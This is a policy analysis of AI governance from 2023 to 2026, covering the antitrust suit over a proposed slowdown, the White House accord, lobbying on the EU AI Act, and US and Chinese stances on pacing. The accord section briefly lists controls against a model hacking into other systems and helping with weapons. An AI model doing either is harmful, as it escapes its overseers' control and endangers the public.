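AI companies may also exert influence through evaluators. Wei and colleagues include private regulators among the intermediaries through which companies can shape policy. Amodei suggested METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, as an example of an embedded evaluator. Olson reports that sceptics point to a long list of financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic. Some safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and accept free use of the companies' models. Assigning evaluators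 at random, as Anthropic's policy proposals allow, would stop a company from choosing a friendly one, but would help little if most qualified evaluators had similar ties.

### The lawsuit against coordination

On 18 September, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) on behalf of all the services' paying subscribers in the US. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

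The plaintiffs' main evidence is the series of endorsements on 12 September. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called for government support for a global effort. US antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain competition but allows them to make similar decisions independently. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that public praise for an essay amounted to an agreement, which may be difficult because the executives did not specify a pace.

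The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding among themselves whether to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for rules or an antitrust exemption. They share much of Amodei's fear, and their lead lawyer warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements controlled its safety.

Amodei had foreseen the problem, and his essay asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let developers hold certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

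Critics of the companies attacked the waiver on other grounds. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, though they want structured talks on safety. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that the companies want to escape existing law through immunity for collusion, a regulator of their own and preemption of state laws. Her list describes the industry as a whole better than it describes any one company. Anthropic asked for a waiver and a new agency but had opposed the 2025 attempt to block state laws. OpenAI had supported that attempt but was willing to start without a waiver.

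The suit makes companies' later statements harder to interpret. Constantin notes that Zuckerberg's reasons for staying out closely match the plaintiffs' case, and that neither Meta nor Microsoft is a defendant. Zuckerberg first gave those reasons three days before the suit, so he wasn't reacting to it, although Meta's lawyers may well have foreseen the risk. After 18 September, any company had a legal reason to avoid endorsing a joint slowdown, whatever its leaders believed, so silence after that date is poor evidence of opposition. Continued support for coordination deserves a little more weight because it carries some legal risk.

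### The White House accord

Eleven days after the suit, leaders from both sides of the dispute signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Trump used "super intelligence" as his new official name for AI in general.

Mascellino describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

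- The company monitors each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including its potential to help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and guards against the model hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
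- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. The accord creates no legal duties and doesn't limit the speed of development.

Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump's leadership for getting the companies to accept responsibility. Yet Sacks had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and the accord did not require them to. Zuckerberg stressed the layers of auditing and the need for the public to trust that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

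Zuckerberg had to shift his position slightly to sign. He accepted outside auditors, which his policy essay hadn't mentioned, and regular meetings with competitors, though only days earlier he had told NBC News that the industry didn't need to coordinate. He therefore seems to have objected mainly to coordinating on the pace of development. All the signatories also had a legal reason to leave pace out, because an agreement on auditing standards is easier to defend in an antitrust case than an agreement to improve products more slowly.

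All three explanations predict that companies would sign. The accord put little burden on them, did not change their ranking and did not require anyone to believe that catastrophe was likely. Refusing a president who had invited them to the White House might have hurt them more. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues had cited limiting regulation to self-regulation as an example of an outcome of regulatory capture. The accord would become such an outcome if it replaced stronger rules that the public needed.

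The split narrowed after two things had changed at once: the accord was voluntary, and it set no pace for development. Earlier cases help separate the effects of these changes. Illinois's S.B. 315 required outside audits without limiting speed, and trade groups representing Meta opposed it. Zuckerberg also rejected a coordinated slowdown in September, when no government was proposing to impose one. Meta thus appears to have objected to both legal requirements and a common pace, and might not have signed the accord if it had included either. Trade groups representing Google also opposed the Illinois bill, but Google supported pacing and proposed yearly audits under federal supervision. It seems to have objected more to state rules than to audits or a slower pace.

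## National champions: governments that shield their own developers

According to the national-champion explanation, a government grants companies the lighter rules they ask for when it is counting on a domestic developer to succeed. France and Germany offer the best test, because each had a young company that hoped to rival OpenAI while the EU was finishing its AI Act.

### How a champion softens a rule

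The process starts when a government links economic growth or sovereignty to domestic AI. AI Now Institute's *Reorienting European AI and Innovation Policy* (2024) describes an official narrative in which Europe missed earlier waves of technology and must invest in AI to avoid falling further behind. A domestic firm then warns that a proposed rule would hand the market to foreign companies, and the government softens the rule to protect the firm.

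Such a warning can change the result of the decision rule from earlier sections. Suppose a government gives its champion a 10 percent chance of winning the race and expects a safety rule to cut that to 5 percent. A domestic victory is worth 100 to the government, and the chance of catastrophe without the safety rule is 20 percent. If a foreign victory is worth 80, the government accepts the safety rule if it lowers the chance of catastrophe to 19 percent. If the champion convinces the government that a foreign victory is worth only 40, the safety rule has to lower that chance to about 14 percent. A government without a champion has no chance of winning to lose, so it accepts the safety rule if it reduces the danger at all.

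A government's resistance to rules that bind its own firm should therefore begin when a champion appears, strengthen as the champion's prospects improve and fade if the champion fails. The government should have little objection to a rule that binds only foreign firms.

### The 2023 fight over foundation models

Foundation models, which the AI Act calls general-purpose AI models, are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the act would have regulated AI mainly by how it was used. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose duties on the developers of foundation models as well.

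Mistral was then two months old. It had only 22 employees, but its representatives soon met the head of the Commission's digital department, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. President Emmanuel Macron also invited Mistral and another startup, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder later wrote that he had made a suggestion and heard the state announce something based on it the following week.

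Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs. He helped organise a letter in which 150 European companies warned that the EU AI Act would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers, state secretaries and Chancellor Olaf Scholz between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers, the company argued that the EU should regulate the applications of AI models but not the models themselves, and the German government adopted that argument.

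In November 2023 the three largest EU countries, Germany, France and Italy, set out their position in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They wanted rules that would let "European players" emerge in the global AI race. They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct.

The only compulsory element was a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and limits. It might list the number of parameters, the intended uses, studies of bias and the results of security tests. A new governance body could check the cards, but developers would face no sanctions at first. The EU could add sanctions later if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct the breaches. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that dropping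 foundation models from the Act would be a historic failure.

Negotiators reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. The deal dropped most of the binding duties Parliament had wanted, including checks on fundamental rights, but it did not give the three governments what they asked for either.

| Issue | Joint paper by Italy, France and Germany | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for all general-purpose models | Model cards under a code of conduct | Binding transparency duties |
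| Stricter tier for the most capable models | Opposed | Included, for models above a threshold of computing power |
| Sanctions | None at first | Fines, available from August 2026 |

Corporate Europe Observatory calls the three governments' campaign largely successful, which is true compared with Parliament's draft, but the governments lost on every point in the table. Their champions lost much less, because GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold at the time, so neither Mistral nor Aleph Alpha faced the strictest duties. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, was also satisfied.

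The timing of France's opposition fits this explanation. In 2022, while still in government, O said that Europe needed more regulation, even if that meant a different framework from the American one. By 2023 he was lobbying for a company the rules would bind, and his shares in it reportedly earned him €23 million. If his earlier remark reflected French policy, France turned against strict rules after a champion appeared. But ChatGPT also came out in between, and it could have made any government keener to have an AI industry.

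### What the Microsoft deal did to the sovereignty argument

On 26 February 2024, about two weeks before Parliament's final vote on the Act, Mistral and Microsoft announced a partnership. Microsoft would invest €15 million and give Mistral access to its supercomputers, and in return could offer Mistral's models to its cloud customers, according to The Next Web's *EU antitrust case against Microsoft-Mistral deal amounts to ‘decisive influence’* (2024). MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that Mistral had been negotiating the deal while it lobbied to soften the Act.

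Mistral's deal with Microsoft weakened the claim that lighter rules would give Europe an independent AI industry. France had defended Mistral as an alternative to American companies, but it now relied partly on Microsoft for computing power and customers. French members of parliament raised concerns about sovereignty and competition in cloud computing, according to Euractiv's *French MPs voice sovereignty, competition concerns after Microsoft-Mistral AI deal*. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, told RTÉ that the deal showed Parliament had been right to keep the safety rules for the most powerful models.

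Some critics suspected that Mistral had been lobbying for Microsoft, and Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to investigate whether Microsoft had used the startup as a front. The overlap in timing doesn't establish this, because Mistral had its own reasons to want light rules. Microsoft's €15 million investment also bought only a small share of the company.

American companies could benefit from the sovereignty argument without any secret arrangement, because rules weakened to help Mistral would be weaker for them too. According to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million to influence EU technology rules in 2025. They told Europe it had to choose between innovation and irrelevance, a similar argument to the one European champions had made.

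Mistral remained politically valuable after the deal because governments that wanted to back a European developer had no alternative. Fortune (2025) reported that by January 2025 startups in Germany and the UK had stalled or stopped making major models, leaving Mistral as Europe's only plausible competitor to OpenAI and Google. Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, a founding adviser to Mistral, called the company "strategically important in Europe".

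### Delays and exemptions, 2025–2026

In July 2025 Mistral's founders joined executives from companies such as Mercedes-Benz and Siemens Energy in asking the EU to delay parts of its AI Act. BeBeez reports that dozens of startups had asked for a pause in enforcement a few days earlier. Mistral still signed the EU's code of practice. Signing did not fully contradict the appeal, because the appeal also covered rules for products that use AI, which Mistral's industrial customers would have to follow.

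The Commission then proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. Early in 2026, ten countries, including France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Poland, asked for more realistic deadlines and a clearer boundary between the Act and machinery law, according to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*.

Germany wanted to narrow the AI Act as well as delay it. Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised business leaders that he would try to exempt industrial AI where possible. His allies in the European Parliament wanted AI in products such as machines and medical devices to be covered by the laws for each sector instead of the Act. This was meant to spare German companies such as Siemens and Bosch double regulation, according to heise online's *Blockade in Brussels*.

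In April, most other EU governments opposed moving the AI rules into sectoral laws, according to *EU countries take position on AI Act changes ahead of crunch-time negotiation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Talks broke down over this question at the end of the month.

Negotiators reached a compromise on 7 May that removed machinery from the Act's direct control where the Act overlaps with machinery rules, but kept medical devices, connected cars and toys within its scope (Bracy, *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*). Parliament approved the changes in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The member states gave final approval on 29 June.

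| Rules | Original start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | Postponed to August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | August 2027 | Moved to machinery law; safeguards due by August 2028 |

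*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) illustrates the practical consequences of the machinery exemption with a hypothetical forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record to show why. The Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards for such machines into machinery law. *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Koever, 2026) reports that the deal apparently also lets the Commission remove further systems from the Act without new legislation.

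Even a government with no companies to protect might have supported delay, because it could seem unreasonable to enforce the high-risk rules before companies knew how to meet them. The standards bodies responsible for explaining how to comply missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first standard only in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates high-risk AI and dismisses the changes as mostly cosmetic because they delayed the rules without fixing that problem.

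None of the postponements affects the duties on general-purpose models, the part of the Act closest to restraint on powerful AI. Germany's own developer of such models, Aleph Alpha, had announced an investment of more than $500 million in late 2023 but was leaving the race to build large models by September 2024 (Bergen, 2024). In 2026 Germany fought hardest for its machine makers, as would be expected of a government that shields whichever industries it has.

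The German case is still an imperfect test, because the chancellor and his party changed too. Merz's Social Democratic partners urged German members of the European Parliament to oppose his exemption, according to CADE's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules*. The Greens in Parliament also opposed it. Yet the German government that wanted lighter rules for foundation models in 2023 was led by a Social Democratic chancellor and a Green economy minister, Robert Habeck. Party alone doesn't explain Germany's behaviour, though it may explain why Merz went as far as he did.

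Germany has also stretched the idea of a domestic champion. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* reports that Canada's Cohere agreed in April 2026 to take over Germany's Aleph Alpha, with the backing of both countries' governments. The companies promised a "globally competitive AI champion" in Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026). If a Canadian-led company can count as sovereign AI for Germany, almost any company from a friendly country could qualify, and the claim that governments shield their own developers becomes harder to refute.

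The pressure has continued. In November Merz called digital sovereignty in AI "a truly existential question" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Chancellor Friedrich Merz says Germany and Europe must build their own AI*). On 3 December Euronews reported that Macron had launched a drive with eight European companies to compete with the US and China (*Macron startet Europas Offensive gegen USA und China im KI-Wettlauf*, 2026). Both leaders still tie sovereignty to domestic AI, so new demands to loosen the Act would be no surprise.

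### Where the AI industry is stronger, business objects more

The second step of the mechanism, in which companies warn against a rule, should be more visible in countries with a larger AI industry. The Commission's 2020 consultation on its plans for AI regulation, which received 1,216 responses, allows a test of this. Researchers excluded responses from private citizens, organisations outside the EU and anonymous respondents, which left 505. Companies and business associations submitted about 40 percent of these, and most of the rest came from universities, campaign groups, unions and public authorities.

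Each respondent rated six possible harms of AI, such as discrimination and threats to safety, and six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The researchers averaged each set of answers and compared the groups with regression models. They also checked whether the gap between business respondents' ratings and everyone else's depended on the strength of the country's commercial AI sector, which they measured with 17 indicators, including the number of AI companies per person and the funding of startups.

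| Group | Concern about AI | Importance of strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Campaign and consumer groups | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including unions | 4.57 | 4.76 |

The gap between business and the other groups was wider in countries with stronger AI sectors. The model predicts that a business would rate strict rules at about 4.4 in a country with the weakest possible AI sector and about 4.1 in one with the strongest possible. Business concern about AI falls by a similar amount, from 4.1 to 3.8.

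This modestly supports the mechanism. A difference of 0.3 on a five-point scale is small, and even the least enthusiastic businesses thought strict rules were important. Technology companies wanted rules about as strict as other businesses did, so the opposition didn't come only from firms that might become AI champions. The answers also predate ChatGPT and Mistral. Above all, they show what companies wanted, not what governments did. A government in a country with a strong AI sector hears more disagreement between business and other groups, and it could side with either.

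### American companies and the China race

American companies make the same argument with China as the foreign threat. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the idea that a country should give up safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He collected examples from the companies' 2025 submissions on the White House's AI Action Plan.

OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the US by 2030, and Google described a "global AI competition" that policy would decide. Both companies cited this rivalry in asking Washington to block state AI laws. Amazon argued that open markets and technological dynamism best served national security.

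Anthropic also cited the threat from China. It warned that American developers might have to move overseas if they couldn't get enough energy, and asked the government to remove barriers to the rapid deployment of AI. In 2023 Amodei had told Congress that an American pause would hand power to adversaries who didn't share the country's values.

These submissions are weak evidence of what the companies believed, because the White House had asked how to sustain American dominance in AI and a lobbyist would be expected to answer in those terms. The policies the companies requested are more revealing. Anthropic cited China to argue for government testing of models and tighter chip export controls, so companies do not always invoke China to oppose restraint. Those policies would still have suited an American developer with a Chinese rival.

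The argument also predates the current AI race. In notes for his 2018 Senate testimony, Zuckerberg described American technology companies as a key national asset and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The measure he opposed was antitrust action, which suggests that large companies can use the argument against almost any rule they dislike.

European and American champions have both opposed strict rules, but from opposite positions. Mistral argued that Europe was too far behind for such rules, and OpenAI that the US could lose its lead. Since a company can make this case whether it is ahead or behind, a government can learn little from it about whether a rule would change who wins.

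Abiri argues that the case depends on three assumptions: that a technological lead lasts, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. He disputes the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months, and concludes that a temporary lead isn't worth giving up safety for. A company could reply that when the gap is so small, even a short delay might decide who leads.

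On the second, he argues that well-designed rules often help innovation, though much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation. He answers the third by arguing that deregulation would also give adversaries better tools for cyberattacks, propaganda and biological weapons. This objection is the hardest for companies to rebut because it applies even if their country wins the race.

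### Did the governments want light rules anyway?

Governments without a champion were not consistently more willing to accept strict rules. Italy had no developer comparable to Mistral or Aleph Alpha in 2023, yet it signed the joint paper. Spain and Poland had no frontier developer to protect, yet they joined the request for later deadlines in 2026. However, most of the countries that resisted Germany's industrial exemption had less to gain from it.

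The US has the most national champions and has defended them abroad under presidents of both parties. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2023) describes a late push by the Biden administration to weaken the draft AI Act. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the Trump administration's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission in 2025 to oppose the code of practice. The two administrations had very different views on regulating AI at home, so their similar behaviour in Brussels is good evidence that governments protect their own companies from foreign rules.

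In Europe, however, governments may have wanted light regulation anyway and used a champion as a popular reason for it. Fudan University traces the omnibus to wider worries about European competitiveness, including those raised in the 2024 reports by the former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta. EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024, and from February 2025 the Commission proposed ten packages to simplify EU laws. A government that supported this campaign would probably have asked for delays to the AI Act even without Mistral.

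The strongest evidence for this view is the joint paper of 2023, in which the three governments opposed a two-tier system even though stricter rules for the largest models would have fallen mainly on American companies. Governments that cared only about their champions should have welcomed those rules. According to The Decoder, the three governments feared that a code binding only the large providers would make people trust smaller European ones less. Opposing the two tiers for this reason is a possible way to protect a champion, but an odd one, since a European developer could have earned the same trust by following the stricter code voluntarily. France and Germany may also have hoped that their companies would soon build models large enough for the upper tier.

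A general preference for light rules explains the two-tier objection and Italy's signature more easily than a wish to protect national champions does. It doesn't explain why France's opposition hardened in the months after Mistral appeared, or why Germany in 2026 risked the whole omnibus, including the delay its companies wanted, over an exemption for machinery. Champions seem to have influenced which rules a government fought hardest, even where it would have wanted lighter rules anyway.

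## The United States and China

The best way to test whether a country's position in the AI race determines its policy is to compare its policy at different times. American developers led the world in 2023 under Joe Biden and still led in 2025 under Donald Trump, yet American policy on restraint reversed within weeks of Trump taking office.

### The same leader under two presidents

In October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the government about the training and share the results of its safety tests. This was a light form of restraint because the order gave officials no power to stop a release.

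Two days later the US, China, 26 other countries and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to cooperate on the risks, but set no limits on development.

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed his own order, which aimed to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. At a summit in Paris that February, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the US refused. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also advised governments to ask who benefits when a large company requests safety rules.

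The decisions of 2023 and 2025 are only partly comparable. Biden's order also covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, so Trump may have objected to those parts more than to the reporting of safety tests. The Paris statement mostly concerned access to AI and its environmental costs, while the Bletchley Declaration concerned severe risks, so a government could sign one and refuse the other without changing its view of those risks.

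### Explaining the reversal

According to figures Abiri cites, the American lead shrank between the two presidencies. A country with a smaller lead has less room to slow down, which could explain why Washington lost interest in restraint.

In December 2023, five weeks after Biden signed his executive order on AI, Trump promised to cancel it. The American lead over China was still large, and he presented the promise as a defence of free speech. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated it, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, the model that alarmed Washington, on the day Trump took office in January 2025. The narrowing gap may have made his later policy more aggressive, but it can't have caused the original promise.

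Donor influence doesn't easily explain the promise either. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump in July 2024, after the platform came out, and Sacks hosted a fundraiser for him only a month before it. Trump's largest donor, Musk, spent more than $250 million to help elect him, but had signed the 2023 pause letter and endorsed S.B. 1047 during the campaign. If Trump had simply followed Musk, he would have been more open to restraint.

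Advisers probably had more influence over what replaced the order. Sacks became Trump's chief adviser on AI after the election. He has since left that post, but he still co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, according to Huxiu. He also supports Innovation Council Action, a political group that planned to spend more than $100 million on the 2026 midterm elections.

Party ideology fits the timing best. It also fits the split in September 2026, when Kamala Harris, Biden's former vice president, called for international agreements and federal oversight of AI, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026). Trump rejected a slowdown that same week, though both faced the same American lead and Chinese challenge. Harris's position was easier to take because she no longer had to govern, but it was similar to the one she had taken when she represented the US at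 Bletchley.

### Britain's refusal at Paris

Britain also refused to sign the Paris statement, although it was neither the leader in AI nor a close challenger. Its government said the text was not clear enough about how global governance would work in practice and did not adequately address national security. Vance had complained about too much concern for safety, so the American and British governments refused for nearly opposite reasons.

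| State | Place in the race, February 2025 | Frontier or aspiring developer | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Leader | Several | Signed | Refused |
| China | Close challenger | Several | Signed | Signed |
| France | Well behind | Mistral | Signed | Signed |
| United Kingdom | Well behind | None under British ownership | Signed | Refused |

Neither market position nor having a national champion distinguishes the countries that signed the Paris declaration from those that refused. Britain refused even though it had no leading company to protect, since Google owns London-based DeepMind. France had been defending Mistral against strict rules, but it signed.

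Critics suspected that Britain wanted to please Washington, which was threatening its allies with tariffs. When asked about this, the prime minister's spokesperson claimed not to know the American reasons. If the critics were right, a country outside the AI race may adopt the position of an ally in it. None of the four explanations covers this.

Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement is also weak evidence that it opposed restraint. The governing Labour Party had promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Britain could still pass those rules without signing the statement, which would not have created them.

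### Trump's answer to the calls for pacing

Amodei's essay of September 2026 forced Trump to respond to a proposal that would actually slow development. The next day, he told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He accepted the need for some regulation but didn't specify any. He said he wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

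On 14 September Trump went further in a social media post, denouncing a "sick conspiracy", as CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026) reported. According to iNews24, he wrote that it was aimed at AI and data centres, and that only China would welcome it. He said the safeguard AI needed was a strong and smart president. He argued that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory powers over AI companies, and urged people not to kill the goose that lays the golden eggs.

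Trump's argument about China works against some forms of restraint but not others. Taken literally, "whoever wins AI wins" means that a Chinese victory would be worth nothing to the US, so W is 0 in the decision rule. Suppose the US has a 70 percent chance of winning, values victory at 100 and would lose 5 by complying with a slowdown that halves the danger. The table shows how large the danger must be before the US accepts the slowdown.

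| Slowdown | If a Chinese victory is worth 40 | If it is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Binds the US alone and lowers its chance of winning to 60 percent | Above 25 percent | Above about 38 percent |
| Binds both countries and leaves the odds unchanged | Above about 12 percent | Above about 14 percent |

Fear of China makes the US much less willing to slow down alone, but hardly affects its willingness to slow down with China. To reject a joint slowdown that both sides could verify, Trump would have to think the danger small, the measure ineffective or its drawbacks large. He told reporters that the warnings wouldn't come true, so his position probably owes more to thinking the danger small than to the rivalry. He could also have doubted that China would comply, but if he thought there was little danger to reduce, he already had a reason to refuse.

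Domestic politics gave Trump another reason to bring up China. AI was an election issue because data centres affected electricity bills, farmland and water. Huxiu's commentary argues that he used the Chinese threat to suppress domestic debate about slowing down. His post supports this reading, since it treated criticism of AI and of data centres as one conspiracy, even though a town can object to a data centre without having any view on catastrophic risk.

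Republicans were divided on the question. According to the commentary, John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had begun discussing regulation of frontier models, and the party's Senate campaign committee worried about losing a seat over data centres. A president who shared Trump's ideology but faced different voters might therefore have answered Amodei more cautiously.

Vance's reaction is harder to interpret. A TechRadar headline reports his remark from that week: *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. He may have been expressing the suspicion of large companies that he had voiced in Paris. The remark was also a fair description of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both asked for mandatory federal rules.

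### Rules that the champions wanted

Those requests create a problem for the national-champion explanation. In Europe, governments softened rules after domestic developers asked them to. In September 2026 the two American developers with the best models asked for stronger national rules, but Washington chose a voluntary accord. According to Basu, the message to the companies was to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. On the day they signed, Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" and promised not to "stifle" the technology.

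The national-champion explanation still holds if the administration regarded the whole AI industry as its champion. The industry was divided, since Nvidia opposed new laws and Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown, and the government sided with the companies that wanted fewer rules. The administration may also have judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were wrong about what would keep America ahead. But if it chose which companies to listen to, it must have had some reason beyond supporting national champions, and ideology is the obvious candidate.

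The government's financial interest could become more direct. Around the time of Trump's June order on voluntary testing, senior officials reportedly discussed acquiring shares in major AI companies, and Altman suggested the idea of OpenAI voluntarily giving up some of its own, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. If the government owned part of a developer, it would lose money whenever its own rules reduced that company's profits. But the policy against binding rules came first, so government shareholding can't explain how that policy began.

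### What China means by governance

China has supported global AI governance throughout the period. In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. It called for keeping AI under human control and testing systems according to their risk. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

These proposals covered much more than safety. The 2023 initiative opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and technological monopolies that disrupt supply chains. This clearly referred to American chip export controls, a restraint that the leader imposes on its rival. Removing the controls would help China catch up, so a trailing state could sincerely support such governance without accepting any limit on its own developers.

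China signed the documents at both Bletchley and Paris, but neither contained such limits, so its signatures are little evidence of whether it would accept them. Still, China has signed or proposed something in nearly every round of these talks, while the US has changed sides, so a leader's policy can be less stable than a challenger's.

### The response to pacing

Chinese officials' only public response to Amodei's essay was critical, which counts against Trump's claim that only China would welcome a slowdown. On 14 September, a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the US. Guo warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would damage global governance. He neither accepted nor rejected a shared limit on development.

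State media attacked the proposal itself. The Communist Party controls the *Global Times*, but the newspaper's articles don't commit the government to a policy. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) argued that the American companies wanted to maintain their dominance. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the companies were trying to turn a short-term lead into permanent barriers. Liu Dian of Fudan University said that established companies could absorb the costs of audits and testing, while later entrants would struggle.

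Much of this argument resembles the charge of regulatory capture that Sacks, an adviser to the American president, had made in Washington, and the article quotes him with approval. Sacks and the Chinese party newspaper agreed about the companies' motives, but he accused the companies of endangering American progress, while the newspaper accused them of endangering China's.

The paper's main evidence was what the companies did. It cited OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power, including $35 billion from Lambda, $45 billion from Nscale and more than $100 billion from Amazon over ten years. These facts show that the companies were still expanding, but OpenAI released the model before Amodei published his essay, so the release can't show that Altman broke a promise to slow down. TechRadar made a stronger version of the point, observing that nobody involved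 had named a future model that would be delayed. Amodei gave an example only in November, when he disclosed Anthropic's pretraining delay.

The *Global Times* also gave a reason why China might dislike a cap. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads in the spring of 2026, more than the American share, and a country that is gaining users could lose out if everyone slows down. However, downloads measure popularity more than capability, and cheap models can be popular without being the best.

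Huxiu's commentary objected to a joint slowdown, comparing Amodei's plan to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in 206 BC at which the host's adviser planned to have a guest murdered. It argued that if China refused a US invitation to slow down too, the US would accuse it of evading its responsibility for safety. If China accepted, the agreement might rely on model tests, monitoring of computing power and outside verification. American industry standards could become the template for all three, leaving China less room to catch up.

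Amodei's plan gave the commentary some support because it combined coordination on safety with continued export controls. He repeated in November that the US should pursue both. In the earlier hypothetical race, halving everyone's speed left the follower 20 months behind after a year. If export controls also cut the follower's remaining speed by a quarter, the lag would be 23 months. Amodei thinks controls are necessary because an authoritarian lead would itself be dangerous, but from Beijing's point of view the plan is a proposal that China fall further behind.

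### Whether a trailing state should want a cap

The catch-up prediction is that trailing actors favour restraint. Whether it should apply to China depends on how the measure would change China's odds of winning and on whether China is already gaining on the United States. In the invented figures below, China values its own victory at 100 and an American one at 40.

| Measure | China's chance of winning | Danger | Cost | Without | With | Stance |
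|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US slows down alone | 0.35 → 0.45 | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0 | 48.8 | 57.0 | Supports |
| Halt that lets China draw level | 0.35 → 0.50 | 0.20 → 0.10 | 5 | 48.8 | 58.0 | Supports |
| Equal cap, if China is gaining | 0.35 → 0.20 | 0.20 → 0.10 | 5 | 48.8 | 41.8 | Opposes |
| Equal cap, if China isn't gaining | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.20 → 0.10 | 5 | 41.6 | 41.8 | Barely supports |
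| Incident channel | 0.35 → 0.35 | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0 | 48.8 | 49.4 | Supports |

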